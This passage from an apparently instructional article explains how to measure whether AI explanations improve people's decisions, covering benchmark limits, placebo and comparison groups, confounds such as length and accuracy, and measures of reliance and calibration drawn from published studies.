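| 5 | 80 (always reject) | 54 (reject when there is a flaw) | 26 |
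| 10 | 80 (always reject) | 80 (always reject) | 0 |

The explanation is most useful in the middle row, where the choice is close. When wrong advice is ten times as harmful, even advice with no visible flaw is too risky to follow, so the explanation can't change what a sensible user does. People may also disagree about how harmful each error is. Doctors may consider a missed diagnosis worse in a younger patient than in an older one. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) suggest repeating the calculation across the whole range of possible harms. If one explanation does at least as well as another throughout that range, people can choose between them without settling the disagreement.

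The six-point limit has two qualifications. First, it applies to the gain over always following the AI, and real users may start lower. People who trust the AI too little might score 74% without the explanation and 84% with it, but they could have gained six of those ten points just by following every answer. Second, real users can usually see both the case and the advice, and an explanation may help them notice something in the case.

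Guo, Ustun and Hullman also prove that an explanation can't improve the decisions of an ideal user who already has the AI's output and all the information behind it. Software calculates the explanation from that information, so it contains nothing new to that user. Developers who offer such explanations are assuming that real users miss something in the information they have. At best, an explanation can raise a real user's score to that of someone who misses nothing in the case.

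Guo, Ustun and Hullman estimated this limit for the decision whether to perform a biopsy, using hospital records and chest X-rays. They chose the scores for illustration: a biopsy earned 1 if the patient had the disease and 0 otherwise, and not performing one earned 0.5. Using all the information about each patient raised the ideal score by about 0.12, or roughly a quarter, compared with using none of it. Explanations that highlighted parts of the image or displayed similar cases contained much less of the useful information on their own. They could come close to the limit only by helping doctors see more in the X-ray.

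### Too much reliance or too little discernment

The benchmark also changes what counts as a mistake. In the 80% example, even the ideal user follows wrong advice in ten cases out of 100 and rejects right advice in four. By the usual definitions these are overreliance and underreliance, yet nobody with the same information could do better on average. Guo and colleagues therefore say that people overrely only if they follow the AI more often than the ideal user, who follows it in 86 of the 100 cases.

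Suppose participants follow the AI in 93 cases and reject its answer in seven, and that the AI was wrong in three of those seven. They score 80 + 3 − 4 = 79%. An ideal user who could reject only seven answers would choose seven with flawed explanations, and the AI would be wrong in five of them on average, for a score of 83%. So participants fall seven points short of the benchmark. They lose three points by following the AI too often and four by rejecting the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call the first loss reliance loss and the second discrimination loss.

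A developer who saw only that participants relied too much might add a warning to be sceptical. If the warning doubled the number of rejections without helping participants tell right answers from wrong ones, they would correctly reject six answers and wrongly reject eight, and their score would fall to 78%.

In the published framework, participants first answer alone, and the ideal decision-maker then chooses between their answer and the AI's. Guo and colleagues applied this framework to the law school test questions from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had attributed the explanations' failure to overreliance. Participants relied on the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss came from choosing the wrong questions on which to follow the AI.

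In an experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this that an ideal decision-maker with both the AI's answer and the person's scored only slightly higher than the AI alone. Participants could therefore improve by catching up with the AI, but they had almost no room to surpass it. In a later analysis by Guo, Ustun and Hullman, explanations in the form of heat maps raised participants' accuracy by 10 percentage points. But heat maps that highlighted random words raised it by seven, so much of the improvement apparently didn't depend on what the explanation contained.

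These benchmarks are hard to estimate for text and images. Each review is unique, so a program that matches every review with its true label will appear to get every answer right, and the benchmark will be too high. Guo and colleagues used this method for their main results, then confirmed their conclusions with a stricter one that groups similar cases.

### Stopping a project before recruiting anyone

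A developer can estimate the limit from past cases with known answers, without recruiting participants. The developer of the 80% system could take 200 cases, generate an explanation for each, and ask two colleagues to mark those that an attentive user would doubt. The colleagues would see what users see and wouldn't know which outputs were right. If they marked 20 of the 40 wrong cases and eight of the 160 right ones, the estimated limit would be six percentage points. With so few wrong cases, the true figure could be from about two to ten.

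If the colleagues marked right and wrong cases equally often, the project could end. Users would be no better equipped than the colleagues to catch the AI's mistakes, so any gain in accuracy would have to come from following the AI more often. A line stating the AI's accuracy might achieve that more honestly and with less effort. The classifier that Xu et al. used was right in ten cases out of 12, so visible flaws would have to be more than five times as common with wrong labels as with right ones before a flaw made the label more likely to be wrong than right. A model that generates an argument for whatever label it receives may well fall short of that ratio.

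The developer might also stop if the limit is above zero but too small to matter. Users rarely gain as much as an ideal user could, so if the limit is one point, the real gain is probably much smaller and might not be worth the time people spend reading the explanations.

A stricter version of the check accounts for what users already know. Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed the other task from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which participants judged the tone of reviews. Almost none of the explanations contained useful information beyond what participants' own answers reflected. The measured effects ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of one. Guo and colleagues conclude that their framework would have predicted this failure, although they made the calculation after the results were known. The stricter check also requires answers from people who haven't seen explanations,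 so a developer would need a small pilot group.

In the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman recommends checking the task, then what people already know, before running the experiment. She argues that if an explanation could improve decisions only a little, the task can't be used to tell whether an explanation method is any good. A researcher can then choose another task, but the developer of a particular product usually can't, and should put the effort into something other than the explanation.

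Some evidence suggests that calculations like these can predict what helps people. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that people improved more with an AI whose predictions contained more information that they weren't already using. A standard explanation also helped more when combined with one that highlighted this unused information. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026) used a model of a partly informed listener to rank explanations for navigating a map. Participants took shorter routes with the explanations that the model had ranked higher. This evidence is less direct because those explanations guided people along a route and didn't justify an AI's output.

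A high limit on how much an explanation could improve decisions is only a reason to test the explanation. In the law school task, participants performed far below the benchmark, but explanations did not significantly improve their decisions.

### Decisions with no agreed right answer

The calculation needs a score for each outcome, but many questions people ask chatbots have no agreed score. Nobody can say for certain whether someone should have left a job or ended a friendship. Seven of the 46 experiments Hullman and colleagues examined were outside their framework for reasons like this, including some about reactions to music and film recommendations. They advise researchers who study such choices to describe what people do without claiming anyone decided badly.

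Researchers can sometimes make a decision scorable by fixing its goal. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), participants chose the ages at which imaginary Americans should claim their Social Security pensions. The instructions gave each person's lifespan and told participants to aim for the highest total payout, so the researchers could measure how far each choice was from the best one. Real retirees don't know when they will die, and some would reasonably prefer less money sooner. The experiment can therefore show whether explanations help people maximise a payout, but not whether they help real retirees make good choices.

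Researchers who fix the goal can also miss a good reason for rejecting advice. A commenter on Hullman's post imagined an AI advising a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation was that the department mistreated women, she might enroll in protest. A score based on regret would count this as a bad decision, even though she might think it was the right one. Hullman agreed that a fuller account of explanations should cover cases where the researcher has defined the decision wrongly.

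Researchers can measure how much an explanation persuades people even when a decision has no right answer. They randomly advise some people to choose one option and others to choose the opposite, with or without reasons. Suppose that, without reasons, 60% choose to leave a job when the AI recommends leaving and 40% when it recommends staying. If the figures with reasons are 70% and 35%, the gap grows from 20 points to 35, so the reasons add 15 points of persuasion. Reasons may also add nothing. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) found that people were no more likely to follow a chatbot's moral advice when it came with an argument. The same was true when they believed the advice came from a moral advisor.

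Researchers can also vary the quality of the reasons, since someone who weighs them should respond more to good ones than to bad ones. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) did this with everyday choices between one's own interests and other people's. Good reasons persuaded people no more than a recommendation with no reasons did, while absurd ones may have persuaded them less. People seem to have checked that the advice wasn't ridiculous and then largely deferred to it. This comes close to testing discernment, because most people can agree that a reason is absurd even when they disagree about the choice.

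Most personal decisions also depend on facts. Someone thinking of leaving a job can be right or wrong about their notice period, their savings and what a new employer has promised. The researcher can check whether an explanation corrects or distorts these beliefs, whatever the person then decides.

What happens afterward is harder to measure but closer to what users care about. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed such a problem said they had followed the advice. More than 60% said they had followed it even when it was hard to reverse or had serious consequences. Yet by then, the well-being of those who had discussed a problem was no better than that of a control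 group who had talked about hobbies. A developer who counted only how many people followed the advice would have considered the advice successful.

That experiment tested advice as a whole, but a developer could use the same measures to compare advice with and without reasons. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week trial with 1,400 American adults that also tracked how much time they spent with other people and how satisfying they found it. With several outcomes, a developer could easily find one that had improved by chance. The developer should therefore state, on the page that defines the decision, which outcome matters most and how much worse it would have to get before they withheld the explanation.

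## Choosing the comparison groups and the test cases

After choosing the outcome that matters most, the developer needs an experiment in which only the explanation can change it. Whether an experiment does this depends on what each group of participants sees and which cases they judge.

### What each group isolates

A full experiment has four groups. The scores below are invented results for the mole app.

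| Group | What participants see | Correct answers | Gain over the row above | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | The photograph | 60% | | |
| Advice only | The photograph and the label | 68% | 8 points | The advice |
| Placebo | The photograph, the label and an empty explanation | 70% | 2 points | The appearance of a reason |
| Real explanation | The photograph, the label and the app's explanation | 71% | 1 point | The content of the reason |

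A developer who ran only the first and last groups would find a gain of 11 points and might well credit all of it to the explanation, even though users would get eight of those points from the label alone. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) avoided this mistake by comparing people with no AI, people with an AI's prediction, and people with both the prediction and an explanation.

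To decide whether to show the explanation, the developer mainly needs to compare it with the advice alone. By adding a placebo group, they can also find out whether the explanation's content matters, and so whether improving it is worth the money.

The placebo should be as long as the real explanation. For the mole app, it might be a text that would fit any mole and any label, such as "The app examined your photograph and compared the mole's features with patterns from many earlier images. The label above was the best match."

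In *Beyond Satisfaction*, the experiment on pension ages, Shymanski, Brue and Sen used placebo explanations that restated known facts. They divided 189 people into three equal groups. One group practised on ten problems with real explanations, one with placebos and one with no explanations, and then all three solved ten more problems without help. The group given real explanations made smaller errors on this test than the placebo group, but the two groups rated their explanations as equally satisfying.

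The same experiment shows why a placebo group can't replace a group without explanations. People given real explanations made smaller errors than people given none, but the difference fell just short of significance, though the difference in the bonuses they earned was significant. The placebo group made slightly larger errors than the group with no explanations, perhaps by chance, so real explanations looked better when compared with placebos. A developer needs the comparison with no explanations, because that is what a product's users would otherwise have.

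### Giving every group the same advice

If one group receives better advice, it will probably make better decisions whatever effect the explanation has. This can easily happen with a language model, because asking it to explain its answer can change the answer. The developer should therefore generate each answer once, store it and show it to every group. If the product's explanation is a reasoning trace, the model should write the trace and the answer together, and the developer can then hide the trace from the advice-only group.

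Palod and colleagues used stored answers in this way. DeepSeek-R1 answered each exam problem and supplied the trace. Other models then wrote summaries and rationales for those answers.

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) took similar care with chest X-rays. Their 85 doctors and medical students believed they were working with four AI systems, but the same image classifier produced all the advice. The advice was right in 70% of cases whether it came with no explanation, a heat map, a written explanation, or both. Yet participants judged the system with heat maps to be about 17% less accurate than the one with text. Since the advice was equally accurate, the explanations must have caused this difference.

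### Why some of the advice must be wrong

When all the advice in an experiment is right, anything that makes people agree with it looks helpful. Palod and colleagues showed each participant four right answers and four wrong ones. The shares of accepted wrong answers in this table follow from the paper's accuracy figures.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
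|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Rationale arguing for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

If the test had included only cases where the model was right, the one-sided rationale would have looked seven percentage points better than the two-sided one. But it also led people to accept wrong answers more often, by 11 percentage points, so the two-sided rationale produced slightly better decisions overall. Each group had only 25 people, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

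Palod and colleagues made half the answers wrong because, with a nearly perfect AI, people who trust everything do well whatever explanation they see. But a mole app that was wrong half the time would be useless, and participants who notice many mistakes may become more suspicious than the real product's users. The developer can reduce this problem by including only somewhat more wrong advice than the product gives, measuring the explanation's effect separately for right and wrong advice, and weighting the two results by how often the product is right and wrong. The number of wrong cases also affects how precisely the experiment can measure the harm.

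The developer must also check whether wrong advice looks different from right advice in the test. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with help from an AI that combined separate assessments of each car's photographs and specifications. They chose the cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether the two assessments agreed or conflicted. Showing people that the assessments agreed made them follow the advice more often, although the advice was no more likely to be right in those cases.

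This design isolates the persuasive effect of agreement, but it also prevents even an ideal user from gaining anything by knowing about the agreement. In a real product, conflicting assessments may well be a sign of error, so showing them could be useful. A developer who wants to predict the effect on users should choose test cases that preserve the relationship between the product's explanations and its mistakes.

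### Crossing the correctness of the advice with that of the explanation

An explanation can be accurate even when the advice is wrong. For example, a written explanation might correctly describe a cloudy patch on a lung that the AI has mistaken for pneumonia. Kayser and colleagues asked three radiologists to rate how factually correct each explanation was, then divided the cases into four types.

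| | Explanation more correct | Explanation less correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right** | Convincing | Confusing |
| **Advice wrong** | Misleading | Revealing |

The researchers expected convincing and revealing explanations to help and the other two types to do harm. A revealing explanation contains mistakes that may alert the doctor to a wrong diagnosis, while a confusing one may make the doctor doubt a correct diagnosis.

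Accuracy across all the cases did not differ significantly among the four displays, but dividing the cases by how correct the advice and the explanation were revealed effects that had cancelled out. When the advice was wrong but the written explanation was fairly correct, participants were 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, participants who read text did 6.6 points better than those who saw heat maps, because they were less likely to reject the advice.

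Text and heat maps together worked best when the explanation was about as correct as the advice, raising accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. Heat maps alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points when the explanation and the advice were not equally correct. Some results were no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the benefit of the combined display remained.

A developer can't show explanations only when they match the advice, because that would require knowing when the advice is wrong. But the developer can have experts rate a sample of the product's explanations and count how many are of each type. If an app often gives accurate descriptions in support of wrong labels, its test should include many such cases.

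Kayser and colleagues measured the correctness of existing explanations and did not assign it at random. X-rays with poor explanations may also have been harder to read, which could account for part of the difference between types. In a stricter design, researchers would prepare two explanations for each piece of advice, one accurate and one containing an error, and choose at random which one a participant sees. However, errors invented by researchers may be easier or harder to spot than those a model makes.

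### Using the same people or different people

Each participant in *Fool Me Once?* judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each display. Comparing each person's results across the displays keeps differences in skill between people from skewing the comparison. Those differences can be large when participants range from students to doctors. Four separate groups would have had only about 21 people each.

Seeing one display can affect how participants perform with the next. A participant who has just read 20 explanations of what pneumonia looks like may read the next 20 X-rays better even without explanations, which would make explanations seem less useful than they are. Kayser and colleagues randomised the order of the displays, made participants take three-minute breaks, and repeatedly reminded them that each display came from a different AI system. Random order spreads the effects of practice and tiredness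 over all the displays, but it can't undo what someone has learned from an explanation.

Another option is to start with the condition people learn least from. *ReLay* (2026), which compared fixed summaries with an interactive language model, always gave people the fixed summaries first, because practice with the model might have improved their later reading. Because everyone followed the same order, the researchers could not fully rule out practice or tiredness as a cause of the difference in results.

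For most explanations, separate groups are safer if the developer can recruit enough people. Each person should still judge both correct and incorrect advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested fact-checking advice this way on 208 people. It assigned each person to one of two kinds of explanation or to none, but everyone saw correct and incorrect advice, given with high and low certainty.

The groups should also judge comparable cases. Palod and colleagues gave every participant the same four problems, so differences in difficulty couldn't affect the comparison on those problems. They also gave each participant four problems drawn at random from a larger set, which made the results less dependent on a few hand-picked ones.

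### Showing advice before or after a first judgment

Participants can see the AI's advice immediately or give their own answer first. Asking for their answer first lets researchers observe directly whether the advice changed someone's mind. But *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) warns that people who have just stated an answer may be less inclined to follow the AI. Participants in that study judged all the cases alone, then judged them again in random order with the AI's help. This puts some time between the two answers, though people may still remember what they said.

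In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction, then saw an explanation, and could revise their answer each time. This design recorded how each person answered with the prediction but without the explanation. However, someone who had already rejected the prediction had to reverse that decision before the explanation could have any visible effect. The design may therefore underestimate the effect of an explanation that a product shows together with its prediction.

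In 206 trials of that experiment where the first answer differed from the AI's, each extra point of confidence in that first answer, on a five-point scale, lowered the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 42%. If committing to an answer makes people surer of it, they will follow the AI less in the experiment than in a product that never asks for their own answer.

Experiments have produced different results on how much the order matters. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries influenced people most when they came before user reviews, and often changed nobody's opinion when they came afterward. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians who consulted an AI first scored 9.9 points higher than clinicians with conventional resources, and those who used it as a second opinion scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between the two orders was not significant, nor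 was it in the experiment by Xu and colleagues.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes how a developer can use the no-AI group to estimate how often people accept advice, without asking them to answer before they see it. Suppose 60% of people without the AI disagree with its label for a particular mole, but only 45% of people who see the label do. Of every 100 people who see the label, 60 would have disagreed without it and 15 of those changed their answer, so the acceptance rate is 25%. The method gives only an average for each case and can't identify who changed their mind.

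A product test should usually follow the same order of steps as the product. The mole app shows its label as soon as it has analysed the photograph, so participants should see the label immediately, and a separate group without the AI should serve as the baseline. If a hospital requires doctors to record their own diagnosis before opening the AI's, the experiment should require it too.

### An experiment with radiologists

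An experiment with random assignment and expert participants can still leave the cause of its result unclear. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each, which gave 2,020 assessments. For each patient, they read a short description, examined one or two scans and typed a diagnosis.

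The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw output from OpenAI's GPT-4, generated with a different prompt for each group.

| Group | Radiologists | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | Average length of output | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | | | |
| Standard output | 24 | 75% | 63 words | 5.0 points |
| List of five diagnoses | 30 | 65% for the top diagnosis, 80% for any of the five | 209 words | 2.5 points |
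| Step-by-step explanation | 23 | 80% | 189 words | 12.2 points |

The gain of 12.2 points includes the value of the advice itself, so the standard output is a better comparison. The step-by-step explanations beat it by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). The standard output sometimes included a brief reason or paraphrased the patient's description, so some of it was closer to a short placebo explanation than to pure advice.

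Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the model's reasoning helps physicians identify and correct its errors. LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich university hospital where several of them work, announced that AI improves diagnoses most when it explains the reasoning behind its suggestions. But the radiologists who read those explanations also received better diagnoses from the model and about three times as much text.

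#### How much one extra correct case could explain

GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly when asked to explain step by step and 15 with the standard prompt. Let r be the share of radiologists who give the right diagnosis when the AI is right, and w the share who do so when it is wrong. If the explanations had no effect at all, one extra correct case in 20 would still raise average accuracy by

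(r − w) ÷ 20.

Radiologists with the standard output followed right diagnoses 81% to 90% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was correct, so 90% is a reasonable, slightly generous value for r. The value of w is less certain. The radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 25% to 31% of the time, but many who rejected a wrong diagnosis may have given another wrong one.

| Radiologists who are right when the AI is wrong (w) | Gain from one extra correct case | Remainder of the 7.2 points |
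|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5 points | 2.7 points |
| 30% | 3.0 points | 4.2 points |
| 60% | 1.5 points | 5.7 points |

The extra case could therefore explain between about a fifth and three-fifths of the advantage, assuming that it was about as difficult as the others and that the two prompts otherwise produced right and wrong diagnoses for similar patients. The rest of the advantage is also uncertain, because the original interval began at 0.3 and lowering the whole interval by even one point would make it include zero.

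Spitzer and colleagues checked for this problem in two ways and got different results. They first limited the comparison to patients for whom all three AI groups matched on whether the diagnosis was correct and whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists were then right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step explanations and 89.6% with the standard output, but the benefit was not significant.

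This is only weak evidence against the explanations. The percentages match eight of the 20 patients. Radiologists without AI diagnosed 77.6% of these cases correctly, so there was little room for improvement. As the researchers point out, the restriction also removed the cases where the AI helped most.

The other check was a regression, which estimated the effect of each format after adjusting for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct. The odds of a right answer were still about two-thirds higher with the step-by-step format than with the standard output. A radiologist who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would be right about 87% of the time.

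This result suggests that more accurate advice doesn't explain the whole advantage. But the regression can only adjust for the differences it includes, and a wrong diagnosis of an easy case differs from a wrong diagnosis of a hard one. Each radiologist also gave 20 answers, and unless the regression allowed for this, the result would look more certain than it is.

#### Did the explanations help radiologists catch errors?

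If step-by-step explanations exposed the AI's mistakes, radiologists who read them should have followed fewer wrong diagnoses. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% with the standard output. Radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses followed the top one in 80% of such cases. The explanations therefore seemed to help radiologists notice errors when compared with the list, but no more than the standard output did.

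Step-by-step explanations differed most clearly from the standard output when the diagnosis was right but the explanation contained a mistake. Radiologists followed 94.0% of these diagnoses when they saw step-by-step explanations and 81.2% when they saw the standard output. The comparison is not exact because the two formats were wrong about different patients, but it suggests that the longer explanations helped mainly by making radiologists accept right answers.

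Spitzer and colleagues defend the varying accuracy as realistic, because hospitals that use different prompts will get different diagnoses. This is a fair reason to compare the outputs as complete products, and the step-by-step version may well be the best of the three. But a hospital could also use the step-by-step prompt and show doctors only the diagnosis, which would give them the more accurate advice with much less to read. The experiment had no group that saw only this diagnosis, so it can't show whether the explanation adds anything.

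A follow-up study could take the advice for every AI group from the same 20 step-by-step outputs. One group would see only the diagnosis, another would see the diagnosis with a 190-word placebo that restated the patient's description, and a third would see the full explanation. Spitzer and colleagues suggest having each radiologist use several formats. This would reduce the effect of differences in skill, but it would not make the advice equally accurate across formats.

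### A checklist of confounds

A confound is something other than the explanation's content that differs between groups and could cause the result. Researchers often try to remove its effect afterward by statistical adjustment. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the length of the output, the length of the radiologists' answers and the time they took, the advantage of step-by-step explanations over the standard output fell from 7.2 points to 2.5.

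That figure is hard to interpret because nearly all the step-by-step explanations were much longer than the standard outputs, leaving few texts of similar length to compare. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) also argues that adjusting for length can remove part of the effect researchers want to measure, because stating a reason takes words. The study found no clear sign that longer explanations predicted people's choices, and it left length out of the main analysis. Using a placebo of equal length avoids the problem by controlling for length in the design of the experiment.

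Explanations also take time to read. Participants in *Fool Me Once?* spent an average of 36.0 seconds on each X-ray without an explanation and 42.8 seconds with a written one. Someone who spends longer on a case may notice more in the image, even if the text is useless.

A display can convey the AI's confidence through a number or through the wording of the explanation. In a study of 220 physicians, *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI* (Prinster and Mahmood, 2024) varied the AI's displayed confidence separately from the type of explanation and the correctness of the advice. A developer who doesn't want to study confidence can show the same figure to every group. Matching the wording is harder, because a phrase like "the border is clearly irregular" both gives a reason and expresses certainty.

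| Confound | How it can mislead | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The group with better advice makes better decisions | Generate the advice once and show it to every group |
| Length | A longer text may seem more thorough | Include a placebo of the same length |
| Reading time | People may notice more because they spend longer on the case | Set the same minimum time for every group, and record the time taken |
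| Displayed confidence | A high percentage or a confident phrase may persuade people by itself | Show the same percentage to every group, and match the placebo's tone to the explanation's |

Before recruiting anyone, the developer can score the stored advice for each group, count the words and compare the confidence shown on each screen. Checking reading time requires a small pilot, which can also show whether people skip the placebo because it is obviously empty.

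## Measuring changes in decisions

Once the groups differ only in the explanation, the developer has to choose what to measure. The cheapest option is to ask participants whether they liked the explanation, trusted the app and understood its reasons, but an explanation can change these ratings without changing what people decide, and vice versa.

### Why ratings can't stand in for decisions

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, a 2020 paper by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, compares two ways of testing explanations. In one online experiment, participants only had to guess what an AI would decide, which was a common test. In another, they made the decisions themselves with the AI's help. Results from the guessing task did not predict results from the decision task. In the decision task, participants' ratings of trust and preference also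 did not predict how well they performed.

The nurses and shift planners in the study by Rollwagen and colleagues liked the explanations they were shown, but the explanations had no visible effect on their choices. Sixteen people at a hospital each reviewed six suggested changes to a ward's schedule with brief reasons, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. In interviews, 32 of their 49 comments about explanations were positive and four were negative. On average, they accepted 4.50 of the six suggestions with reasons and 4.44 of the six without. Their confidence in their decisions was also nearly the same with and without reasons.

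Eye-tracking glasses did show a change in where participants looked. With explanations on the screen, they spent 24% of their viewing time on the advice, up from 19%, and 65% on the schedule, down from 73%. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that participants took the explanations as reassurance and did less checking of their own. That would be harmful, and nothing in the favourable comments suggested it. But the experiment can't confirm it, because the researchers counted how many suggestions participants accepted, not whether they were right to accept them. With only 16 participants, the researchers could also have missed a modest change in acceptance.

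Ratings can also change while behaviour stays the same. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 NASA researchers to edit two texts of about 300 words that a language model had drafted from papers on Mars exploration. Participants could question a chatbot about the papers. For one text, they used an interface that split the chatbot's answers into separate claims, matched each claim to evidence in the papers, and flagged unsupported or missing claims. For the other, the chatbot only linked its sentences to passages in the papers, as commercial products do.

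Average trust in the language model was 3.68 on a seven-point scale with the detailed interface and 4.22 with the simple links. The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft people kept:

reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced ÷ words in the longer version).

A score of 1 means the participant changed nothing. The average was 0.75 with the detailed interface and 0.73 with the links, so people who trusted the model less kept about as much of its text. More than half the participants mentioned a lack of time, since the instructions suggested about 20 minutes per text. Some may have had doubts but no time to act on them.

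This measure of reliance has its own weakness, because it counts changed words rather than corrected errors. An editor who deletes the draft's only false sentence scores as more reliant than one who rewrites several accurate paragraphs.

Asking people whether an explanation is easy to understand is no better a substitute for measuring their decisions. After each exam problem, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. People said yes 83% of the time for one-sided rationales, which a different model had written afterwards, and 57% of the time for the reasoning traces. When they said a trace had helped, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they said it had not. The traces for wrong answers may have been more confusing, which would have made those answers easier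 to reject. If so, a developer who rewrote confusing traces to make them clearer might remove a useful warning.

Ratings and interviews are still worth collecting because they can help explain a result. Three participants in the nurse-scheduling study had not noticed the explanations, which a developer would want to know before rewriting them.

### Counting what people do with advice

Most measures of reliance compare a participant's first answer, the AI's advice and the participant's final answer. In an invented example, two groups each judge 100 moles before and after seeing the app's label, which is right for 80 of them. One group sees only the label, and the other also sees an explanation. Nobody changes an answer that matches the app's label.

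| First answer | App's label | Moles | Right final answers, label only | Right final answers, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 15 | 21 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All cases | | 100 | 71 | 75 |

The same counts give six common measures.

| Measure | Formula | Label only | With explanation | What it hides |
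|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right final answers ÷ all answers | 71% | 75% | Whether people caught mistakes or just followed more advice |
| Overreliance | Wrong labels followed ÷ all wrong labels | 70% | 80% | Whether people would have made the same mistake alone |
| Underreliance | Right labels rejected ÷ all right labels | 19% | 11% | Whether people also reject wrong labels |
| Switching | Answers changed after advice ÷ all answers | 19% | 27% | Whether the changes were improvements |
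| Relative reliance on AI | Switches to the right label ÷ cases where only the label was right | 50% | 70% | What people do when the label is wrong |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept ÷ cases where only the first answer was right | 60% | 40% | What people do when the label is right |

Overreliance is the easiest of these to misread, because it includes wrong answers that participants had chosen before they saw the app's label. The label-only group's rate was 70%, or 14 of the 20 cases where the app was wrong. In ten of those 14 cases, the participants had already chosen the same wrong answer as the app. They changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the label in only four.

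A developer who measured only overreliance could also mistake general distrust for good judgment. If an explanation were so confusing that people rejected all advice, they would never follow a wrong label, and overreliance would fall to zero. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people rely on AI appropriately. Thirteen measured overreliance, but only eight measured underreliance.

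Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed the two relative measures in 2023 to separate the effect of advice from mere agreement, so both leave out cases in which the participant and the AI start with the same answer. A developer needs both measures because they can change in opposite directions, as they do in the example. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found this pattern in a real experiment. Explanations that included examples led to more relative reliance on AI than feature-based explanations did, and to less relative self-reliance than no explanation. The sizes of these effects were very uncertain. The 95% interval for the loss of self-reliance, for instance, ran from 1.0% to 24.6%.

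Such uncertainty arises partly because relative self-reliance uses only a small part of the data, ten moles out of 100 in the example. A participant who judged only 12 moles, two of them with wrong labels, might provide one usable case or none.

The relative measures also require users to answer before they see the model's output. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected this first answer, but the mole app shows its label immediately. Its developer would do better to record how often people follow right labels and how often they follow wrong ones, which requires only their final answers.

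### Confidence and time

Participants can also state how likely they think each of their answers is to be right. The simplest measure of calibration compares these statements with the results:

calibration gap = average stated confidence − share of answers that are right.

If people in the label-only group are 80% confident on average and right 71% of the time, they are overconfident by nine points. If people who also see the explanation are 90% confident and right 75% of the time, they are overconfident by 15 points. They make fewer mistakes than the label-only group but are less likely to suspect the ones they make, so they may not seek a second opinion.

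Errors can cancel out in an average, as when people are too confident about melanomas and not confident enough about harmless moles. Researchers therefore usually group answers by stated confidence and check each group separately. For example, they check whether people are right about 90% of the time when they say they are 90% sure.

Well-calibrated confidence can also be useless. Someone who is right about 75% of moles and reports 75% confidence for every one has no calibration gap, but their confidence doesn't indicate which moles need another look. The developer should also check whether people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, physicians who read written explanations were more confident when they were right.

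Calculating a calibration gap requires confidence as a percentage, which can be compared with the share of right answers. Rollwagen and colleagues measured confidence on a seven-point scale, where uncertainty bands lowered the planners' average from 5.00 to 3.94. Those scores can't be compared with a share of right answers, and confidence was not significantly related to performance, so these figures don't show whether the planners became too cautious or had been overconfident before.

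Time is easy to record, and it matters to users who make many decisions a day, but the total doesn't show how they spend it. In the scheduling task, participants looked at the three main parts of the screen for an average of 163 seconds without explanations and 162 seconds with them. But with explanations, they spent about 20 seconds less on the schedule and correspondingly more on other parts of the screen. Longer times are also ambiguous, since people may be checking the advice or the explanation may be confusing them.

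### Separating discernment from readiness to accept

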